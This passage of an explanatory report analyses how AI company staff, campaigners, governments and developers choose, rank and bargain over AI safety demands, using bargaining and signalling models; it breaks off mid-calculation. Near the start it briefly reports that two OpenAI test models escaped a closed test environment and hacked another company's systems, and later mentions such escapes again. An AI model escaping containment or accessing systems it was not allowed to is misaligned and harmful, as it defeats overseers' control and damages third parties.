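# How stakeholders choose and order their demands for AI safety commitments

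## Who presses for AI safety commitments, and what do they demand?

An AI safety commitment is a stated promise by a company or government, whether voluntary or binding, about what it will do to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence. A company might promise to test a new model before selling it, for example, or to let outside experts examine how it trains its systems. Such promises often follow a demand, which is a specific action that a group presses a company or government to take. Commitments do not always match demands, since a company can commit to something nobody asked for or grant only part of a demand.

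Most demands concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of these companies have a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced such a framework, and noted that many of the frameworks' measures are voluntary.

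What to ask for became a pressing question in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked another company's systems (Gold, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, CNN). Days later, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to help develop tools for controlling the speed of AI development. By September, staff at several companies were organising in encrypted chats and at private dinners, according to The Irish Times, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were also calling for a slower pace.

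### The four groups and their means of pressure

Staff, civil society, governments and the developers themselves make most of the demands. They differ in leverage, meaning what each can impose on or withhold from the party it bargains with.

Staff can withhold labour by resigning, or by staying and refusing some of the work. IPS Journal points out that engineers who build generative AI are expensive to hire and train and hard to replace. Lovely reports in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that workers who voted to unionise at Google DeepMind in Britain have considered "research strikes". They would keep making small updates to products such as Gemini, Google's AI assistant, but avoid work likely to improve them significantly.

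The extent of this leverage is less certain. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists five economic factors behind workers' bargaining power: the employer's product, the structure of bargaining, the technology of production, general economic conditions, and the employees' own commitment to collective action. AI staff are weak on at least one of these, since only 1.3 per cent of workers in American professional and technical services belong to a union, according to Andrias, in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*. Changes in the technology of production may also weaken their position, because a company whose AI systems could do AI research would need far fewer researchers. Lovely expects this to happen eventually and argues that staff should think carefully about how to use their leverage before it does.

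Civil society groups have no such labour to withdraw, and they apply pressure mainly through companies' reputations. These groups vary widely, and the backers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include a teachers' union, an actors' union, a congress of Christian leaders and the campaign group Pause AI. Their influence depends on customers, investors and recruits who could take their money or talents elsewhere. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that in November 2026 at least 80 researchers, executives and academics called Anthropic reckless just before its shares began trading, and that one of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, urged investors to think twice. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* records that the sale went ahead as the biggest initial offering in history, so the warning evidently did not deter many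 investors.

Wiblin, who hosts a podcast that covers AI risk, thinks public criticism has achieved a lot for modest effort. He attributes this partly to companies' fear that staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire people. If he is right, much of the effect of bad publicity depends on how current and potential staff react to it. Campaigners can also turn to officials with legal powers. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* reported that more than 50 Californian labour and nonprofit organisations asked the state's attorney general to hold OpenAI to its promise to benefit humanity.

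Governments can legally require what others can only request, and they can punish companies that do not comply. They are also large customers, and their pressure does not always favour more safeguards. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to supply the Pentagon without guarantees against domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label that Lovely says had previously been applied only to firms with ties to adversary governments. Governments' legal power also does little for campaigners if legislators will not act. Federal AI legislation had largely stalled by late 2026, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that to change once Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027.

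Developers press one another as well as governments. A developer can offer to hold back if a rival does the same, but such agreements are hard to reach in private. The Irish Times reports that companies worry that an agreement among themselves to slow down would raise antitrust concerns, and that Chinese start-ups with competitive models might overtake them in the meantime. This is probably one reason developers take some of their demands to governments.

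Companies also press one another quietly, through the people they recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes asking recruits who came because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and is defending his own company's strategy, so his account explains how such pressure could work but not how strong it is.

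### Seven kinds of demand

The demands themselves fall into seven broad kinds.

- Disclosure: a developer tells the public or a regulator what it is building and what has gone wrong. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, whom the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes, wants more openness about frontier training and about the models that companies use internally.
- Testing and outside evaluation: somebody other than the developer checks its models or its safety work. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, asked OpenAI, which had just dismissed them, to keep its promise to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside a developer.
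- Protection for staff who speak up: in 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked AI companies not to enter into agreements that forbid criticism over risks, as The Hill reported. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection falls short because it concerns illegal activity, and no law yet covers many of the risks that worried them, according to VentureBeat.
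- Security: a developer keeps thieves away from its model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Amodei's proposals include protection for weights and for confidential algorithms, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).
- Limits triggered by a capability threshold: a developer adds safeguards to a model, or holds it back, once the model can do some specified dangerous thing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such promises "if-then commitments" and treats them as a key part of safety frameworks.
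- Restrictions on use: a developer refuses to let customers put its models to certain purposes. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to hold out against military pressure for looser rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reported.
- Pacing or a halt: pacing means deliberately controlling, and if necessary slowing, the rate of frontier AI development, while a halt stops some or all of it. In September 2026 more than 60 organisations and experts asked for a halt, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

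Demands of the same kind can differ greatly in scope. The Google and OpenAI staff were concerned with particular military uses. Andrias recounts that in April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to reject all classified work because they believed nothing less could guarantee that the company would avoid those uses. On pacing, Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help train its successors, which would let most other development continue. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, wants a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Supporters would lift the ban only with strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build such a system safely and controllably, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

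### Whom to ask, and how firmly to bind them

A group also has to decide whom to address its demands to. One company can act quickly on a demand about its own conduct, but it bears the burden alone if its rivals do not follow. A demand on all companies at once spreads the burden, though any one of them can refuse. A government can bind every company in its jurisdiction, but several governments would have to act together to bind all AI companies.

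Stakeholders also choose how binding a commitment to demand. A voluntary commitment relies on the company to keep its word. A contractual commitment binds the parties to an agreement, as when DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014 on terms that ruled out military use of its technology. A statutory requirement binds everyone the law covers, whether or not they agree to it.

The same concern can lead to different demands. The Google and OpenAI staff asked their own employers to keep AI out of mass surveillance and autonomous killing. In Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands*, a group of worker organisations wanted Congress to ban both uses.

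| Demand | Who presses | Addressee | Force | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise of outside auditors inside the company | Former staff | One company | Voluntary | Korbak and colleagues |
| Drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks | Current and former staff | All advanced AI companies | Voluntary | The Hill |
| Guarantee no domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons | A developer | One government, as customer | Contractual | Lovely |
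| Require tests by state agencies or licensed third parties | A developer's chief executive | One government | Statutory | InfoCom |
| Stop frontier AI development worldwide | Civil society | Several governments | Would need law in each country | Business and Human Rights Centre |

The argument for legislation is that voluntary commitments tend to weaken over time. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compared AI governance arrangements and found that the frontier laboratories' voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design. Companies revise them unilaterally, and when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to do the same. InfoCom reports that Amodei makes a similar argument, that one company backing away from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. The argument for asking companies directly is that it is faster.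 Wiblin thinks events are moving too fast to wait for legislation every time, and that fierce public criticism can work sooner.

### Why nobody can press for everything

A group that put all seven kinds of demand to every addressee at once would run short of attention, signatures and goodwill.

Attention is the resource most obviously in short supply. The Irish Times reported that by September some AI workers were joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. The letters also compete with each other for attention. The blogger Simon Willison noted that in July 2026 the staff statement on pacing came out within days of an open letter about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on human rights, thinks workers can make gains against technological threats but may have to pick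 the right battles (CalMatters, *Fearing AI will take their jobs, California workers plan a long battle*, 2025).

The more a letter claims, and the more bluntly, the fewer people will sign it. thezvi judged that the July statement struck about the best available balance between a strong message and many signatures. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that takes a very grave view of AI risk, thought it played down the danger too much. Neither can prove the point, since nobody circulated a harsher version to see who would sign.

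Goodwill matters most to people who must keep working with the other side. Some researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have called for a pause in training increasingly powerful models, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Staff who press him for it may use up goodwill they need for requests he would consider.

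Demands for a national rule can also conflict with demands for strong state rules. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have created a power to halt dangerous training, but would also have barred American states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluation or report incidents. Wiblin objected that the federal power would be very hard to use and that the bill would undo most of the AI laws of California, Illinois and New York. The company has said it will rewrite that part, and Amodei's November proposals would let states go further than a federal minimum, InfoCom reports.

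Other demands depend on one another. A capability threshold is of little use unless somebody tests whether a model has crossed it, and an outside tester needs access to the model. If several countries agree to a slowdown, they need some way to check that each is keeping to it. Korbak and colleagues argue that outside evaluation works badly if employees are afraid to talk to the evaluators.

### Priority and sequence

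Because demands depend on one another, a group must decide both which demand matters most (priority) and which to press first (sequence). The two can differ. Wolfe, for example, considers it urgent to build the capacity for verifiable international coordination, but he would start with domestic transparency because the public and policymakers cannot decide about the pace of AI without information.

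Deadlines can also determine which demands come first. In his November essay, Amodei backed three bills on technology exports while lawmakers were negotiating whether to attach them to defence legislation that had to pass by the end of the year, according to The Business Times. That deadline was a reason to press for the bills then, regardless of how they ranked against his five principles for AI safety law. Practicality also affects the order. Of the three steps in Amodei's September plan, Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, the only one a company could take without a government.

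Groups do not always make clear whether they rank their demands by importance or by urgency. Korbak and colleagues numbered their three recommendations to OpenAI but did not explain which of these the order reflected. A company that assumes the first demand is the most important may grant it and expect the pressure to stop, when the group meant it only as a start.

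## Why would a company grant a demand, and when does it believe a threat?

A company that receives a demand can grant it, refuse it or offer something smaller. Economists who study bargaining start from what each side would get without a deal, which they call its outside option. For a researcher, that might be a job elsewhere, or the same job with the demand refused. For the company, it might be several months with an understaffed team.

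### The range of acceptable deals

The standard model of bargaining comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which gives negotiation between an employer and a labour union as one of its examples. Nash assigned the value zero to the outcome in which the two sides do not cooperate, and measured every possible deal by how much each side gains over that outcome. He considered only cases in which both sides could gain, and assumed that they are highly rational, equally skilled and fully aware of each other's preferences.

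A deal is possible if it is better for the company than refusing and gives the staff more than they would get by walking away. Sometimes no deal meets both conditions, because the least that the staff would accept is worse for the company than refusing. One side then has to change what the other expects to happen without a deal, because skilful negotiation cannot produce terms that both would accept.

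Suppose staff demand a safety measure that would cost the company 20 units, and 100 of them sign a letter threatening to leave if it refuses. Each departure would cost the company 3 units. If managers think each signer has a 10 per cent chance of leaving, they expect to lose 30 units, so they grant the demand. If they think the chance is 5 per cent, they expect to lose 15, so they refuse. Whether the same letter succeeds therefore depends on how likely managers think the signers are to leave.

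In general, the company grants the demand if

*number of signers × chance that each leaves × cost of each departure > cost of the demand.*

With these numbers, the chance that the signers leave has to exceed about 6.7 per cent for the company to grant the demand. Doubling the number of signers or reducing the demand's cost to 10 would halve that threshold. Staff can also argue, without making a threat, that the measure would cost less than managers fear. Campaigners can give the company more to lose from refusing by damaging its reputation.

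The measure might also come in stronger and weaker versions. Suppose the staff would rather carry out their threat than accept a version that costs the company less than 10. If managers put the chance of leaving at 10 per cent, both sides would accept any version that costs between 10 and 30. At 5 per cent the range shrinks to between 10 and 15, so the staff could get a weaker version but not the full measure. At 3 per cent the company would accept a cost of at most 9, so no deal is possible.

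A company may also consider whether giving way would encourage further demands. If it thinks a concession would lead to another demand that would lose it 15, its total loss from conceding rises from 20 to 35. It would then refuse even if it expected to lose 30 by refusing.

### How the two sides divide the gain

Nash's solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. He derived it from a few assumptions, including that the parties will not settle on one deal if another would be better for both, and that parties in identical positions gain equally. Suppose a unit of cost to the company is worth a unit to the staff, and the range of measures both sides would accept runs from 10 to 30. A measure costing *x* then leaves the company 30 − *x* better off than no deal, and the staff *x* − 10 better off. The product is largest when *x* is 20, where each side gains 10. If the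 range runs only from 10 to 15, the same rule gives 12.5. The company's belief about the staff's resolve therefore affects both whether they get a measure and how strong it is.

In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein modelled the haggling itself, which Nash had not done. In his model, the two sides take turns to make offers, and each round of delay makes a deal less valuable to them. The side that loses less by waiting gets more. Suppose each round takes 10 per cent off the deal's value to the staff and 20 per cent off its value to the company. If the staff make the first offer, they get about 71 per cent of the gain. If the two rates are swapped, they get about 36 per cent. A developer about to launch a product or an employee with no savings may therefore be in a weak position.

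A better alternative does not always lead to a better deal. Suppose two equally patient sides are dividing 100 units, and one of them could get 30 elsewhere. That side would lose by giving up an equal split to take the 30, and the other side knows it, so the outside offer should make no difference unless it exceeds 50. A common way of applying Nash's model instead gives that side its 30 plus half of the remaining 70, or 65 in total. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the two predictions against each other, and the one based on whether a bargainer would really leave performed well. By this reasoning, an AI researcher gains little from an outside offer that managers are sure the researcher would never take.

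An outside offer that is better than the current job sets a minimum for the renegotiated wage. *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* models a worker who receives such an offer and reopens talks with the employer. If both are patient enough, the wage can settle anywhere between the outside offer and the full gain from continuing to work together. The worker may also leave, even though both could have gained from a deal.

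Real disputes are often slow and costly, but in Rubinstein's model the parties agree immediately. *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2011) contrasts this immediate agreement with strikes and protracted haggling. Economists expected hidden information to account for the difference. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon similarly asks why wars recur when they are so costly. If both sides knew how a fight would end, they could settle on that result and save the expense. But in a dispute over AI safety, staff have some idea whether they would leave, while managers have to guess.

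### Cheap talk and costly signals

Staff can tell managers that they are serious about leaving, but people who would never leave have the same reason to say so. A statement is called cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether or not it is sincere. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a listener can still learn from cheap talk if the speaker's interests are close enough to their own. As their interests diverge, the speaker can convey less, and eventually nothing. Managers who share their staff's worries about safety may therefore learn a good deal just by talking to them.

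Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh showing that costless messages about several issues can convey information where messages about one issue could not. This is probably because ranking demands means giving something up. Staff who tell managers that they care more about outside evaluation than about pacing weaken their own case on pacing, whereas staff who claim to care intensely about everything give up nothing.

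If the company would not otherwise believe their threat, staff may need a costly signal, which is an act that a sincere person would be willing to take but a bluffer would not. Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 using the example of job applicants. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, but able people need less effort to earn a degree, so a degree can indicate ability even if the course taught them nothing useful.

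Among staff, sincere employees may differ from bluffers in how much they want the demand met. Suppose sincere staff value the safety measure at 8 each and bluffers value it at 2. If a step that requires a sacrifice of 5 would secure the measure, a sincere employee gains 3 by taking it, while a bluffer would lose 3. Only the sincere take the step, so managers can tell them apart. The table applies the same calculation to acts that require different sacrifices, assuming that each act would secure the measure. The sizes of the sacrifices are again invented.

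| Act | Cost | Gain if sincere | Gain if bluffing | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign anonymously | 0 | 8 | 2 | Both |
| Sign by name | 1 | 7 | 1 | Both |
| Give up some shares | 5 | 3 | −3 | Only the sincere |
| Give up all shares and leave the industry | 9 | −1 | −7 | Neither |

A manager may hold it against staff who sign by name, but here that risk is too small to deter bluffers. A few acts that require a greater sacrifice, such as giving up shares, can put more pressure on the company than many signatures. If sincere staff are certain to leave after a refusal, seven people who have each given up shares threaten the company with a loss of 21, which is enough to win a demand that costs it 20.

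The calculation changes if the step might not work. A sincere employee who values the measure at 8 should give up 5 only if the chance of success is above 62.5 per cent. One researcher among hundreds will rarely have that much influence. So if nobody makes a sacrifice, managers cannot conclude that nobody cares, because staff may just think a sacrifice would achieve nothing.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

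*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a threat believable. Sinking costs means spending resources in advance, for example by mobilising troops. Tying hands means making it damaging to back down later, for example by making a public threat that voters will remember.

Staff can either sink a cost or tie their hands. An employee who gives up shares sinks a cost. An employee who publicly promises to resign by a certain date unless the company adopts a measure ties their hands, because they will be embarrassed if the company refuses and they stay. In the example, a sincere employee who wins the measure comes out 3 ahead after sinking 5, but 8 ahead after staking 5 worth of embarrassment on a public promise, because they avoid the embarrassment when the company gives in.

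Fearon finds that leaders in his model do better on average by tying hands, even though doing so creates a greater risk of war. The equivalent risk for staff is that managers misjudge them and refuse. Staff must then leave or lose face, even if both sides would have preferred a compromise. Nobody in the model bluffs with either signal, but Fearon acknowledges that this does not seem to hold in every real case.

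Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens and also improves the chance of winning a war. When his model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible. An outside job offer is similar in some ways, because it takes effort to get and makes the employee better off if talks fail. A manager should take a threat to leave more seriously after seeing such an offer, but the employee could still be bluffing.

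Backing down may also bring less punishment than Fearon's model assumes. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) finds that domestic audiences relatively rarely punish leaders for it, and tend to do so when the public already favours a hard line. Colleagues may be just as forgiving. If hundreds of people sign a threat to leave and nearly all stay, nobody stands out, so a mass letter probably binds its signers less than an individual promise would.

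### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

The best-known mass threat by AI staff succeeded. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. Ninety-five per cent of staff then signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. They threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI cites the episode as evidence that technical staff have more power than people assume.

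This threat was believable because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire the whole workforce, and the signers said so in their letter. They could leave together and continue similar work under the same chief executive. In the worked example, 95 signers with even a 50 per cent chance of leaving would threaten the company with a loss of 142.5, about seven times the cost of the demand.

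The letter, however, was about who should run the company and did not ask for a safety measure. According to Transformer, several of the staff most concerned about safety appear not to have signed it, though one of them, Jan Leike, did call on the board to resign. The episode shows that staff can reverse a board's decision very quickly when nearly all of them agree and have another employer ready to hire them. Staff with a safety demand may have neither advantage. Microsoft had good commercial reasons to hire the people behind a product it had invested in, but few employers would have similar reasons to hire people who refuse to build more powerful models. A rival developer might hire them if they were willing to keep building such models, but that would move the dangerous work elsewhere without stopping it.

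Quitting is also weak evidence of conviction when staff can leave comfortably. This matters more to legislators and the public, who have to decide whether a warning is sincere, than to the company, which loses the staff whatever their motives.

### Three resignations

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI over safety in April 2024. Transformer reports that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He said he had given up his shares in the company so that he could criticise it after leaving. This made it hard to dismiss his criticism as self-interested. But it gave him no direct leverage over OpenAI, because he no longer had any labour to withhold.

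Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there and two months before any of his shares would have become his to keep, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain by inflating the company's value. In his announcement, he wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day.

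Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. At a Stanford event in November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked whether the shares undermined his credibility. Coxon agreed they were "blood money" but said he liked money, as reported in NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He added that he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a sincere person refuses a sacrifice that seems useless, but someone who simply wanted the money could say the same.

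A few days later, after ridicule on social media, he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The promise costs him little until he pays, so for now it commits him more through the embarrassment of breaking it in public than through money already spent.

A sacrifice can show that someone believes a warning, but not that the warning is correct. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners in future.

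David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI carried weight because he had led the drafting of the company's current safety framework and overseen safety reports on 12 major launches. In an essay that thezvi quotes at length, he asked AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, such as aviation and nuclear power. He also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wanted it before companies build significantly more capable models. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the critique substantive and said that Robinson had not arrived with fixed opinions about existential risk.

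According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, and that it pauses training when it needs to. In the reported reply, OpenAI did not promise to recruit from other safety-critical industries. Robinson had expertise and inside knowledge to offer, but like Kokotajlo and Coxon he could no longer threaten to leave.

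### How one departure can lead to others

Resigning shows that an employee's threat to leave was serious, but an employee who has left can't make the threat again. In the example, suppose the company refuses and the ten most committed signers leave. The company has already lost 30 and would lose another 20 by granting the demand, which might not bring anyone back. Managers may also conclude that the other 90 signers, who stayed, will never leave. The departures give the company a reason to concede only if managers come to expect more resignations.

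Whether more people follow depends partly on how many others each person needs to see act first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter called this number a threshold in 1978. In a group of 100 researchers, one might be willing to speak out alone, another after one person has spoken, another after two, and so on up to 99. The first would set off the second, and eventually all 100 would speak out. But if the researcher who needed one example needed two instead, and everyone else stayed the same, the first would speak out and nobody would follow.

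The two groups have almost identical opinions but behave completely differently. Silence among staff is therefore weak evidence that they are content, and neither managers nor organisers can easily predict what one resignation will lead to.

thezvi thinks that Coxon provided the tipping point for a "preference cascade", in which people reveal views they had kept to themselves because others have begun to do so. There is some support for this. Two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed parts of his account while remaining at the company, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. However, more than 1,300 employees had already signed the July statement on pacing, and escapes by AI models from their test environments had alarmed many researchers. Coxon may have prompted others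 to speak, but some of them would probably have done so anyway.

Organisers can make it easier to join by collecting names privately and publishing them only once an agreed number of people have signed, so nobody has to go first in public. Companies can discourage people from joining, intentionally or not. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 may have made some colleagues more cautious.

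### Leaving or staying

Hubinger and Marks show that staff can issue a stark warning without resigning. Nolan reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Both can still influence the company's work and threaten to leave. But managers may take their decision to stay as a sign that they will put up with a great deal. Their work may also help the company build the systems they fear.

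Coxon is unsure that he was right to leave. He told the Stanford audience that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back to an AI company, according to NDTV. Later that month he told AFP that there was not enough time for safety research and that only political action would slow the companies down, The Standard reported. If he is right that only political action would work, resigning publicly may do more than staying, because it reaches voters and politicians.

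The strongest argument for staying may be that less worried people could replace the concerned employees who leave. The next safety demand would then attract fewer signatures, and managers would have less reason to fear a walkout. Brookings suggests that the replacements will often have similar ideas, but OpenAI's experience after the 2023 letter gives some reason to doubt this. By May 2024, eight people known for their concern about safety had recently left, according to Transformer, though the company had reportedly dismissed two of them over alleged leaks. OpenAI had also closed its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling highly capable AI.

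Departing staff can also start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI. Brookings argues that such companies put pressure on the old employer by showing that a different approach is viable. But Coxon complained that Anthropic had itself become locked in a race, so leaving to build a safer company can add another competitor to the race that worried its founders.

Automation may reduce the value of both choices. Brookings repeats an AI technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people once knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, but such scarcity may not last. If AI systems took over enough research to halve the loss from each departure in the example, from 3 to 1.5, managers who expect 10 per cent of the signers to leave would face a loss of 15 instead of 30, and they would refuse. They would grant the demand only if they expected more than 13.3 per cent to leave.

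If staff expect their position to weaken in this way, they are the impatient side, and the company can gain by stalling. This supports Lovely's advice that staff should think about using their leverage soon. The few researchers who supervise the automated work may be an exception, because they could become harder to replace than they are now if companies still need people to check what AI systems have done.

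## Which demand should be pressed first?

Staff who expect their leverage to shrink may get only one or two serious attempts at winning anything, so their choice of first demand matters. Campaigners and legislators have a milder version of this problem, because a year spent on one demand leaves less time and goodwill for the next.

### Six criteria for ranking demands

People who rank demands usually consider some or all of six things:

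- Risk reduced: how much danger the measure would remove, compared with what the company would have done anyway.
- Chance of success: how likely the company or government is to agree.
- Ease of checking: whether outsiders could tell if the company was keeping its promise.
- Durability: how long the measure would last after public attention moved elsewhere.
- Cost to the company: what the measure would take in money, delay or lost business.
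- Effect on later demands: whether winning this one would make others easier or harder to win.

The simplest way to rank demands is to multiply the risk each would remove by its chance of success. Suppose demand A would remove 10 units of risk and has a 60 per cent chance, while demand B would remove 40 units and has a 10 per cent chance. On average, A would remove 6 units and B would remove 4, so A ranks first. But if A is a voluntary promise, and there is an even chance that the company will drop it before it reduces any risk, A's average falls to 3 and B ranks first.

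The burden a demand places on the company is hard to score. Managers will agree more readily to a demand that is easy to meet, but it may be easy because it changes very little. A company that accepts a burdensome measure gives outsiders better evidence that it takes the danger seriously.

The demands that are easiest to check may not be the ones that reduce risk the most. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety framework, but it is much harder to check whether the developer could stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its model weights, partly because publishing the details of its defences would help thieves. Yet a thief with the weights could remove many of the model's other safeguards.

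The right weights also depend on who is asking. Staff can see whether their employer is running the tests it promised, so they can reasonably ask for things that outsiders could not check, at least while they work there. A campaign group that expects to lose the public's attention within months should probably give more weight to durability.

### How experts have ranked practices and risks

Several research teams have asked experts to rank safety practices, research topics or dangers. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) is an early example, now mainly of historical interest. In April 2023, the team sent 92 experts 50 statements about what developers should do. The 51 who replied, about half of them from AI companies, scored each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

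The 50 statements scored 1.39 on average, and a majority of respondents agreed with 49 of them. Risk assessments before release and tests for dangerous capabilities scored highest, at about 1.9 each. The least popular idea, that developers should notify one another before releasing a powerful model, scored 0.4. Company staff gave higher scores on average than academics, 1.54 compared with 1.16.

The survey by Schuett and colleagues is little help in choosing which demand to press first, because respondents approved of almost every practice listed. An expert could strongly agree with both outside audits and pausing dangerous training without having a view on which to demand first. Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording had raised the level of agreement. They also acknowledged that they had not specified when developers should adopt each practice, so some respondents may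 have been thinking of the next year or two and others of the approach of AGI.

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked each of 76 experts to pick from a list of 27 measures the ten that would work best together. Almost two-thirds included external audits before a model's release. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and risk assessments before release were also popular.

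Some measures ranked differently as part of a set than they did alone. A ban on high-stakes uses rose, while access for outside researchers fell. Experts apparently thought the value of one measure depends on which others are in place, which is useful for deciding what order to demand them in. However, Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law already required every measure, that companies carried them out properly and that a capable regulator oversaw them. The rankings therefore don't account for a demand's chance of success, or for most of the difficulty of checking and enforcement. Only 8 per cent of respondents came from industry, so the survey included few people who would have to carry out the measures.

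In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) came closer to multiplying value by the chance of success. They asked 53 experts to score areas of technical research for importance and for tractability, meaning whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress, and multiplied the two averages. Eight areas came out as highly important but not tractable on that budget, including supply chain security and ways of eliciting knowledge from models. The ratings rest on few responses, with only three or four per score for the top-ranked area. They also concern research, which a funder can often pay for directly, whereas a campaigner needs the consent of the company or government that would have to act.

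*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that sensible criteria can produce different rankings. Fourteen people at a workshop scored areas of AI security, and seven other experts judged how difficult each would be. The team ranked the areas by importance and by cost-effectiveness, which compares importance with the effort required and the attention an area already gets. Only two areas made the top ten in both rankings: sharing information about threats and incidents, and managing the risks of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

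The top area on the paper's list of important areas is missing from its list of cost-effective ones, and vice versa. The most important is a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI, and the most cost-effective is a public collection of security tools and guidance. Some of the team disclose that they work for companies that sell the kind of services they recommend, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias.

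In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge risks rather than remedies. They defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that competition between developers and states would cause a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments continued as they were. With pragmatic safeguards, the estimate for competition was no longer above 10 per cent, but those for environmental harm and unemployment were. The risks that look worst today therefore differ somewhat from those that experts expect to remain after ordinary precautions, and a group has to decide which to work on.

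*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a smaller exercise, held in 2024, in which 29 European experts judged the desirability and feasibility of proposals separately. This separation is useful because a campaigner may reasonably postpone the most desirable measure if it isn't yet feasible. But a proposal's feasibility can change once another demand has succeeded or failed, and a single feasibility score doesn't capture that.

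### Two demands in different orders

Demands A and B show how much this can matter. If both measures would last and neither demand affects the other, pressing both is worth 6 + 4 = 10 in either order.

Suppose, however, that winning A would raise B's chance from 10 to 30 per cent, perhaps because it brings in new supporters. Pressing A first is then worth

*6 + (0.6 × 0.3 × 40) + (0.4 × 0.1 × 40) = 14.8.*

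The middle term covers the cases where the group wins A and then pursues B with better odds. The last term covers the cases where it loses A and its chance of winning B stays at 10 per cent.

Winning A could also let the pressure subside. Supporters may go home and journalists may lose interest, so that B's chance falls to 2 per cent. Pressing A first is then worth

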